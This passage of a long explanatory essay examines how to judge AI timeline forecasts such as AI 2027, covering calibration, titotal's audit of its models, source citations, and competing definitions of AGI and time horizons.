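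This check requires more than medians, so one reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked the group to publish how its whole probability distribution had changed over time.

Kokotajlo's forecasts give some reason for suspicion. His median date for AGI was 2027 in December 2022 and the end of 2030 in January 2026, so after three years it was no closer. But his median then moved about a year and a half earlier, and Lifland's has also moved in both directions, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025 and then to 2035 that November.

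It is also a good sign when authors say in advance what evidence would change their forecast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's post that he would expect earlier dates if benchmark results, especially time horizons, kept growing fast or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He would expect later dates if revenue only doubled or grew less than that. He thought the benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two. By April, time horizons were still growing fast, and he moved his dates earlier, as he had said he would. He also lowered the time horizon he required, but that change is harder to judge because he had not said in advance what performance would justify it.

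A forecast can become harder to prove wrong when a revision changes the milestone along with the date. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. A year later, his median for an automated coder, which the group considers a somewhat weaker milestone, was mid-2030. The superhuman coder would presumably come later, so comparing the two dates understates the delay. The group had reasons for the switch and says openly that the milestones differ, but readers should also ask for an updated date for the old milestone.

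Conditions can have the same effect. Since August 2026, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that this had been unclear before, and that some of the forecasters had assumed it while the supplementary materials implied the opposite. Stating this condition makes the forecasts clearer, but if a government slows AI down and the milestone is late, the forecasters can say that the condition wasn't met. They should therefore state in advance how large a slowdown would violate the condition.

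### Carlini's test for overconfidence

Ranges can be too narrow, and we can sometimes show this before anyone knows the answers. In November 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to answer about 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complained that people with strong opinions about AI tend to make claims that nobody can refute, such as "AIs can never reason". He asked for the probability of an event in half of the questions, and in the other half for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

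*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) describes a forecasting question about what share of the participants in a well-known programming contest the best AI system would beat. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but most people gave narrow ranges, and at most half of the ranges could contain the true answer, whatever it turned out to be. If the group had been well calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would have contained it.

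Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad. That makes it less likely that a single surprise caught many careful forecasters at once. His respondents were volunteers from his own readership, so the result doesn't show how professional forecasters would do. The questions concern 2027 and 2030, so they can't all be scored yet.

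The three forecasts in AI 2027's supplement pass this test, because all three ranges include every year from 2027 to 2040. The models behind them did less well. On May 7, 2025, about five weeks after publication, Lifland corrected his simpler model in response to criticism, which moved the end of its 80% range from 2039 to 2052. His overall forecast already extended past 2050 because he had not trusted the model completely.

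### Likelihood and confidence

Writers who don't want to fill their text with numbers can use words with fixed meanings. The best-known example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2010 guidance for authors defines these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
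| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC separates likelihood from confidence, which has five levels from very low to very high. Confidence depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. For example, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, with very high confidence, because more research would not change the figure. Lifland's December 2025 forecast also gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by mid-2032. But the AI Futures Project says that many of its model's inputs are intuitive guesses and that experts are nowhere near a consensus. In the IPCC's terms, an automated coder by mid-2032 was about as likely as not, with low confidence. Three months later, Lifland's median moved to mid-2030.

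American intelligence agencies also use words with defined probability ranges. These ranges can be wide. On some scales, "likely" covers both 67% and 95%, and readers who haven't seen the definitions will supply their own. A scenario that uses these words should therefore define them near the beginning and give exact numbers for its most important claims.

### Can a story carry percentages?

Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wrote AI 2027 because it knew of no good scenario that played events all the way through. Giving a probability for every theft, vote and product launch, or constantly reminding readers that events might go differently, would make such a sequence hard to follow. So many probabilities would also give a false impression of precision, since the authors have no real estimate for many of the details.

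Authors can state their uncertainty without interrupting the story. Footnotes work well for individual events, and AI 2027 has many of them. But they are a poor place for a fact that changes the meaning of the whole document, such as the difference between the modal year and the medians, because many people, including journalists, never read them.

A scenario can show uncertainty by branching into different outcomes. AI 2027's two endings show how much could depend on one committee vote, but they split only in late 2027, after the superhuman coder has arrived. They therefore don't show uncertainty about timing, as a branch in which coding automation takes until 2032 would have. Each branch also needs a probability, or readers may assume that two endings are equally likely.

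The best way to state uncertainty about a scenario's main claims is a short table of probabilities before the story. AI 2027 could have covered timing in two sentences under its title: "2027 is our most likely single year for a superhuman coder, but our forecasters' medians range from 2028 to 2033. We assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down."

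## Do the calculations and sources support the conclusion?

Forecasters can state their uncertainty clearly and still have weak grounds for their numbers. The dates in Lifland and Jurkovic's supplement rest partly on two computer models, which anyone can test because the code is public. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long audit of both models and found errors, arbitrary choices and a poor match with past data. Lifland and Jurkovic accepted some of these criticisms and rejected the rest.

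### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The authors call the simpler model "time horizon extension". It runs many simulations, drawing most of its inputs at random from ranges the forecasters chose. Each simulation goes through the same steps:

1. It starts in early 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. It draws a doubling time. The median is 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. METR had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 on, though the second figure came from few data points.
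3. It picks a curve. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes equally long. On the superexponential curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and on the subexponential curve 10% more. Lifland gave these curves probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%.
4. It lets the time horizon grow until it reaches the level a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median for this threshold was 10 years of work, and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
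5. It adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and takes off about one month because companies have better models internally than the public has seen.

Lifland thought an AI able to do six months of real work would probably be enough. He raised the figure to 10 years because METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and because the people METR timed were not the best experts. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

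Lifland and Jurkovic count 2,000 working hours in a year. Ten years is therefore 20,000 hours, which is 80,000 times the 15-minute start, and getting there takes log₂(80,000), or about 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's threshold takes about ten. With the median doubling time, the third and fourth steps give these results:

| Months to reach the threshold | Lifland (10 years) | Jurkovic (1.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
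| Exponential | 73 | 45 |
| Superexponential | 37 | 29 |
| Subexponential | 168 | 71 |

These are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The model shortens them because AI that helps with research should speed up its own improvement. In Lifland's median case, a superhuman coder makes algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they otherwise would. The model treats algorithms as half of AI progress and computing power as the other half, so overall progress is (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75 times as fast. At that speed, a month of progress takes about six days. The speed-up starts small in 2025 and grows gradually.

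The model applies this speed-up to all three curves, so even the "exponential" version accelerates in calendar time. titotal complained that readers would not realise this, and the authors agreed they should have explained it better.

### Forty-five months from any starting point

titotal's central finding concerns the superexponential curve. The supplement describes the curve in words only, but the equation behind it is short. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for n doublings is

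4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. On this curve, the time horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times before month 45 and becomes infinite then. The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the threshold.

If the best AI of early 2025 had been 60 billion times worse, able to do only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would have needed about 36 extra doublings to reach Lifland's threshold. Those doublings increase the time needed from 73 months to 234 on the exponential curve, but only from 37 months to 45 on the superexponential curve.

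A Reddit user called mambo-12345 had already tried a start of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, which inspired titotal to look more closely. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved from 2027 to 2035 because the simulation also includes runs on the slower curves. The starting point therefore matters in the model as a whole, though it hardly matters on the superexponential curve.

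Lifland replied that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because the arguments for such growth are stronger for long tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, but agreed that the experiment had exposed a real fault and that the inputs needed more uncertainty.

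This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but the problem also appears with realistic inputs. The next table shows a small sensitivity test of the same formula, using Lifland's threshold unless the table lists a different one.

| Input changed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 months | 37 months |
| Threshold of 1,200 years instead of 10 | 104 months | 41 months |
| First doubling takes 7 months instead of 4.5 | 114 months | 57 months |
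| Each doubling takes 5% less time instead of 10% | – | 51 months |
| Each doubling takes 15% less time instead of 10% | – | 28 months |

Lifland's range for the threshold goes up to 1,200 years, but on the superexponential curve, moving from his median to that extreme adds only four months. The 10% figure matters much more, since halving it adds 14 months. Yet the forecasters used 10% in every simulation and didn't explain why. They also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's measurement has a margin of error.

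Lifland later let the 10% figure vary, and the median moved by only one month. The figure can still matter, because random draws above and below 10% largely cancel out in the median. The effect of disagreement about the figure becomes visible only when someone deliberately changes it.

### The more complicated model

The authors have defended themselves by pointing out that they prefer their other model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with the date on which AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, a METR test made up of AI research engineering tasks. The model then adds the time needed to get from that test to the real job. Three forecasts of this time, in months at the 2024 pace of progress, look like this:

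| What AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handle large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Run several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Work fast and cheaply enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

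The medians in the three columns add up to 42.5, 32.6 and 74.6 months, though these sums only roughly match the median total times. All three columns use the same model structure, so the differences come entirely from the forecasters' judgement. Jurkovic describes his number for feedback as mostly an intuitive guess. No one can check most of these numbers against data yet, because they describe the progress of systems that don't exist.

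titotal found that the simulation's RE-Bench step uses date ranges that the forecasters entered themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland and Jurkovic also fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and found that AI would reach their target score of 1.5 some time in 2026, but the simulation never uses this curve. titotal first claimed that the supplement hid this, then withdrew the claim because one of its tables lists the ranges. Lifland said that the curve had informed the ranges.

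The sensitivity test for the curve was also misleading. The authors had to assume a maximum possible score, and they reported that changing it made little difference. But they had tried only values around 2.0, well above the target of 1.5. With a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach the target. In December 2025 they added the words "within this range" to their claim.

titotal showed that a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores with no assumed maximum levels off almost at once, at about 0.5, as if AI had nearly stopped improving on the benchmark. Lifland replied that this ceiling makes no sense because good solutions already score 1.0, and his argument is the stronger one. When data can't determine a number, forecasters have to use outside judgement, but readers need to know which results come from data and which from judgement.

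### Does the model fit the past?

A backcast runs a model backwards to see whether it reproduces what has already happened. In titotal's backcast, AI's help with research made AI progress about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. By Jurkovic's own estimate, this help had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

A programming error caused much of the mismatch. Suppose AI help makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast at the end. The authors meant to let only the extra speed grow, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway through, but their code let the whole multiplier grow, from 1.1 to 8.5, which gives 3.06. The model therefore greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up research in the years before a superhuman coder. Correcting the error moved the median about nine months later.

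The curves for time horizons didn't fit well either. With the research speed-up included, titotal found that the median superexponential curve missed METR's historical data badly and the exponential one came closer. After correcting the error, the authors found that the superexponential curve fitted much better and the exponential one worse. They admitted that the better fit was luck, because they hadn't checked the curves against past data before publishing.

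Even a good fit to past data would be weak evidence for a forecast, because curves that fit about equally well can give very different predictions. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points: the superexponential curve and one on which growth speeds up more gently. The curves were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 the superexponential curve gives an infinite time horizon and the gentler one gives a horizon of a few months.

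titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust:

- Two very fast superexponential curves reach both forecasters' thresholds by the end of 2026.
- If the pace of 2024–2025 is the new normal, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029.
- If growth speeds up gently, the dates are mid-2029 and mid-2031.
- If METR's long-run trend continues, they are 2031 and 2035.
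- If progress levels off soon, AI never reaches either threshold.

titotal endorsed none of these curves and didn't claim that they were equally likely. The authors liked this part of the audit and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog.

### What the authors accepted and what they defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied in a comment in June 2025. They paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewards finding errors, and they withdrew one argument for superexponential growth, which was that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. As titotal had shown, this change makes recent progress look faster than it was, so it counts against superexponential growth. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They initially wrote that the audit would not change their overall median significantly, then edited the comment to say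 that it might.

By then Lifland had already revised both models, mostly in response to suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, who also received $500. The revision is dated May 7 but appeared on the website in June. Its largest change took better account of diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more research than the last. This alone delayed the median in the time horizon model by 13 months. Lifland also changed when superexponential growth begins. It begins at once in about a quarter of the simulations, and in most of the others after the time horizon has grown. titotal saw no reason to expect such a delayed start, but Lifland argued that extending the time horizon from 100 to 1,000 years should be much easier than extending it from one day to ten.

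*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) gave a fuller answer in December. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The response attributes only nine months of this delay directly to titotal, for the programming error.

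They did not give way on superexponential growth. They now think they should have given it more than 45%, and they have two main arguments:

- An AI that is much more capable than people in general would beat them at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Growth at a steady doubling time never gets there, so the doublings must become faster at some point.
- Very long tasks depend mainly on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long task to another. An AI that can manage a 1,000-year project probably needs to learn little more for a 2,000-year one, whereas a two-minute task may need knowledge that a one-minute task doesn't.

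The original supplement contains an objection to the infinity argument. METR measures how often an AI succeeds, without comparing it to a person. If even a brilliant AI fails more often as tasks get longer, its horizon stays finite. A more serious problem is that the general argument doesn't establish the particular curve. Even if both arguments are right, the doubling times might start to shorten only after the time horizon reaches ten years, or might shorten by 3% each time. In either case, the date for a superhuman coder would be much later than in the original model.

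In June, Lifland estimated that someone who was very confident that doublings don't get easier, but accepted the rest of his revised model, should still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%. So 2027 is still possible without the superexponential curve, but much less likely. The forecast also depends on the research speed-up. When titotal removed the speed-up from the original benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland's median moved four years later.

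### The model that replaced it

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one that covers the automation of coding, then the automation of research taste, then the intelligence explosion. The new model also corrects the old overestimate of the research speed-up.

The replacement did not solve the problem of the curve. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, built a simpler model for comparison, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He counted 33 adjustable numbers in the AI Futures Project's model. One of them sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Changing this number alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine this number.

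Kwa's own model has eight adjustable numbers and doesn't use time horizons. It tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and concentrating on fewer tasks multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f). That labour doubles if AI does half the tasks and rises a hundredfold if AI does 99%. More labour and computing power produce better algorithms, which raise f further. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that algorithms were becoming five times as efficient each year.

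Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032. He made several cautious choices, such as never letting automation reach 100%, and his date is less fragile than the AI Futures Project's. It depends most on how quickly algorithms become harder to improve and how much better AI must get to automate more tasks. A pessimistic value for just one of these generally doesn't push the date past 2036.

Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. His result supports the broad claim that research could be almost fully automated in the 2030s if trends continue, but does not independently confirm it. He started from the AI Futures Project's model, took his inputs from other forecasts and from asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the work. He also doubts that anyone can test the model against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. His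 result also doesn't support the timing in AI 2027, since 2032 is five years later than the date given there.

### Can a flawed model still help with decisions?

titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The complaint is that people took this one for rigorous research and based major life decisions on it. titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty and warns against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

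The authors replied that people can't avoid the question. A student deciding whether to go to law school has to pay now for a career that may last 40 years, and ignoring AGI amounts to betting that it is far away. Without a model, people usually rely on intuition alone, and the authors think combining intuition with an imperfect model is better. They also agree with titotal that nobody should take steps that would be disastrous if AGI came late.

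But a model can do worse than intuition if its precision makes people too confident. A commenter on the audit gave the example of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that European politicians used to justify spending cuts in the 2010s. Other researchers later found that a spreadsheet error had left several countries out of one of its averages.

Whether AI 2027's model is accurate enough depends on the decision it is used for. The corrections cut its probability for 2027 from 55% to 30%, so no one should have relied on it for a choice that made sense at 55% but not at 30%. A government's decision to prepare an emergency plan would still have made sense after the correction, because it only requires the chance to be more than negligible. The model also helps identify what people disagree about. Before titotal's audit, few readers could have known how much the forecast depended on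 whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

### Do the sources say what the scenario needs?

Citations need checking too, because a link makes a claim look established even if few readers open the source. Oscar Davies, another critic, claims that AI 2027 repeatedly misrepresents the reports it cites. His detailed example concerns iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, an AI uses extra time and computing power to produce better answers than it normally would. Developers then train it to give answers of that quality directly, and the improved AI repeats the process.

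In the scenario, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) brings huge returns in early 2027. The scenario cites one paper for its claim that self-improvement for general intelligence "had seen minor successes before". *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* tested a version of IDA on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 connections. The method is meant to have a human break hard problems into easier ones, but in these experiments a hand-written algorithm did this. The paper states that its results don't show whether people could do it for real tasks, and it leaves a convincing real-world demonstration to future work.

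Davies is right about this citation. The report describes a minor success, but not one for general intelligence. It would better support the scenario's weaker claim, a few sentences later, that early versions of IDA have worked on problems with clear answers.

The scenario then makes a more important claim, that by 2027 models have become good enough at judging subjective things, such as the quality of a piece of work, for IDA to improve them at many tasks. No existing report could prove this prediction, but readers need some reason to expect the step from problems with clear answers to problems without them, and the cited report explicitly doesn't provide one. One commenter read the link more charitably, as pointing to an early version of something the authors expect to improve. In that case, the authors should have told readers that researchers had tried the idea only on toy problems. Davies's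 broader charge of repeated misrepresentation would need more examples as thorough as this one.

The timelines supplement has a less serious problem of the same kind. It cites METR's report to show that progress has been faster since 2024, possibly because companies had begun to train AI for tasks with many steps. METR does suggest this cause, but adds that the training could be a one-time boost, after which growth would slow. The supplement leaves out this warning and uses the explanation to support superexponential growth.

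A graph in AI 2027 also differed from both its source data and the forecast's own model. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 30 minutes, when METR's figure was 15, and left out METR's two oldest models. The authors told titotal that those models' horizons were too short to be meaningful, but the graph left out GPT-3, with a horizon of two seconds, and kept GPT-3.5, with one of eight seconds. The caption described doublings that get 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The curve did not come from the model, and Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. These discrepancies matter because Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander later plotted new AI systems on versions of this graph and presented the match as weak evidence for their forecast.

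### What a failed calculation leaves standing

An audit like titotal's can show that a model doesn't support its conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 15% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, then raises that to 35% after reading the supplement. If the audit convinces the reader that the model is worthless, the estimate should return to about 15%. It should fall further only if the audit also provides evidence that progress will be slow. titotal's audit provides little such evidence, and five of its six curves reach both thresholds within about ten years.

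Kokotajlo later recalled that AI 2027 first placed AGI in 2027 because that was his median forecast at the time. He had based it on arguments about training AI for longer tasks and on a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. The finished models came later but did influence the forecasters, and Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 largely because of them. Refuting the models therefore leaves his original reasons in place. But a reader can check those reasons much less easily than the code, and they deserve less weight than a tested calculation would.

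New data can also support one part of a model without supporting the rest. Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2026 estimates of the doubling time, 4 and 4.5 months, fit the original estimate of 4.5 months. But if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen to about 3.3 months after a year, so the new estimates don't support that part of the model.

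## Are the key terms defined in a way that others share?

Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need, but they shared a written definition of "superhuman coder". Forecasters who give a date for AGI often have no such shared definition, so two of them may be predicting different events.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Readers of AI scenarios will often see forecasts from three organisations. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, runs one question about a "weakly general AI" and a harder one about the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting other events). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives FRI's latest dates for AGI. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish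 in leading AI venues, and asks separately about high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour. It collected its newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Term | What has to happen | Median date | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | One system passes a Turing test, a language test, a maths exam and a video game | August 2028 | July 2026 |
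| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes a harder Turing test and several other tests, including robotics | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, experts) | Most of the panel agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | Unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 | December 2024 |
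| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | For any occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 | December 2024 |

The medians span 70 years. Under a looser definition, AGI may already have been achieved. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said that AGI already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for.

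Metaculus has the most concrete definitions, but they have odd consequences. For the weaker milestone, *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists four tests. The AI must convince judges that it is human, score at least 90% on questions that require everyday knowledge, and reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The rules also require its training data to contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Since companies train their models on much of the internet, a very capable AI could fail this condition, or outsiders might be unable to check it. The question could therefore stay open long after AI has all the abilities it was meant to test.

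*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the harder definition is both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other AI, so an AI that could do every office job might not qualify. But it doesn't test whether an AI can carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so an AI might qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The intelligence explosion in AI 2027 needs no robots, so Metaculus's 2032 date is weak evidence for or against that scenario.

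The Forecasting Research Institute's definition comes closer to what most people mean by AGI. It requires an AI that is on sale, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. But a footnote in the same article uses a different threshold, defining AGI as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

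The 2050 date is also easy to misquote, because it assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 80% × 50%, or 40%. The experts put the 75% point at 2065, which gives an overall chance of about 60% by then, so the year with an even chance lies somewhere between the two. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

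### The same survey, 56 years apart

If AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Of the two AI Impacts milestones, full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet researchers put it 56 years later. In the 2023 survey the gap was 69 years, with medians of 2047 and 2116.

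Different groups answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any one person gave contradictory answers. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, but suspect that the definitions and the form of the questions contribute. People thinking about occupations may picture a surgeon or judge and think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

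Because of this gap, one writer can cite the survey to say that AI researchers expect machines to outperform people by 2042, while another can cite it to say that they expect human jobs to last until almost 2100. The sample is also limited. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, about 10% responded, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

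Even specialists can misread such definitions. One example is in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people then checked and revised. It explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires "economic deployment", but AI Impacts asks when the machines *could be built*, whether or not anyone uses them.

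The same abbreviation can also stand for different milestones. AI Impacts uses HLMI, short for high-level machine intelligence, and includes physical tasks in its definition. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and reports a median of 2030 from an earlier survey. Comparing 2030 with 2042 therefore means comparing forecasts of different milestones, made by different people.

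### How much disagreement is left?

Forecasts of AGI can vary widely even when forecasters share a definition. 80,000 Hours describes a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters used Metaculus's definition of AGI and gave it only a 25% chance by 2048. They answered before the release of ChatGPT, which caused many people to expect AGI sooner. In October 2025, the Metaculus question by Anthony (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had a median of June 2033. Its range spanned almost 17 years, from October 2028 to June 2045, although the forecasters all had the same criteria.

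Even when two forecasts use the same criteria, it can be hard to tell how much they disagree. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money betting market, copies the Metaculus criteria and shows a date in 2036, about four years later than the Metaculus date. Part of that gap may come from the choice of statistic, because Manifold displays an average and Metaculus displays a median. In a right-skewed forecast, the average is later than the median. The Manifold date also reflects trades by only 23 people.

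Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. They point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A shared definition at least makes that disagreement visible. FutureSearch has used one to track how several researchers' forecasts change over time. It defines AGI as the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

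### One model, two time horizons

Measurements can be as ambiguous as definitions. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the model's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. At a 50% success rate, METR put it at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

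Both figures describe the same model on the same set of tasks. A scenario writer could use the first to claim that the model completes about four in five software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, or the second to claim that it completes about half of those that take two working days. A 50% success rate can be very useful if someone can easily check the result and try again, but it is much less useful if a mistake could go unnoticed for months. A time horizon measures how long the task takes a *person*, so neither figure supports the claim that the AI can work alone for 16 hours. The figures also don't cover jobs unlike METR's software tasks.

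Confusing the two would throw a forecast off by more than nine months if time horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April. Sixteen hours is about 5.2 times as long as 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings.

It can also make experts seem badly out of touch. In the spring of 2026, the institute's median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would achieve 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. A journalist could have correctly reported those dates alongside a "16-hour" AI that already existed.

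The test setup matters as much as the success rate. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model has in view.

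A scenario that compares companies should use the 62.7% score, because the standard harness tests every model under the same conditions. The 99.9% score would support a claim about what people can achieve with Astra and the right software around it. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so a graph that plotted one after the other would show an improvement that never happened. A prediction that "AI will solve ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" would be right or wrong depending on which test setup counts, which most forecasters wouldn't have thought to specify.

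### How to write a question that someone can settle

A usable definition specifies an event that outsiders can observe, a threshold, who will measure it, and a date. "AI will transform science" has none of these. "AI will score 90% on a science test by 2028" has most of them, but people could still argue about who runs the test and under what conditions.

The measuring body can be a panel of experts, as in the FRI's definition of AGI. This helps with events that no single test captures, but it changes what the forecast means. The institute had to correct results it first published in *Introducing LEAP*, which presented its expert panel. It had asked what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress, then reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. titotal also explained this error in detail. If every forecaster is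 certain that 25% of the panel will choose "rapid progress", their forecasts imply that the chance of most of the panel choosing it is zero, not 25%.

One of the institute's scenarios also shows why vague sentences are hard to score. In the rapid scenario, as Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* summarises it, AI could complete years of research in a matter of days. This doesn't specify which research, how good the result must be, or how much help people may give. A version that someone could settle might read:

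> Before January 1, 2031, will the UK AI Security Institute publish a test in which an AI system at least matches the original results on 10 of 20 unpublished computer-based research projects? Each project must have taken a human team two years or more. The AI must work without human help for at most seven days per project, and reviewers who don't know which results came from the AI must make the comparison.

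The event is a published test result, the threshold is 10 of 20 projects, and the institute measures the result. The question should also specify what happens if nobody runs the test. Cancelling the question would be fairer than counting it as a "no", since the AI might have passed.

The new question is narrower than the original sentence. It leaves out laboratory work, where cells take time to grow however clever the AI is, and the choice of ten projects is arbitrary, so a "no" would not prove the rapid scenario wrong. Authors can keep the broad sentence in the story and put the question in a note, ideally with two or three other questions that test different parts of the same claim.

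The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar attempt to define "acceleration". In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. This question is much better than asking whether progress will "speed up dramatically", though the forecasters would still need to agree on how to measure six years' progress to find out who was right.

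### What shared scenarios did for climate research

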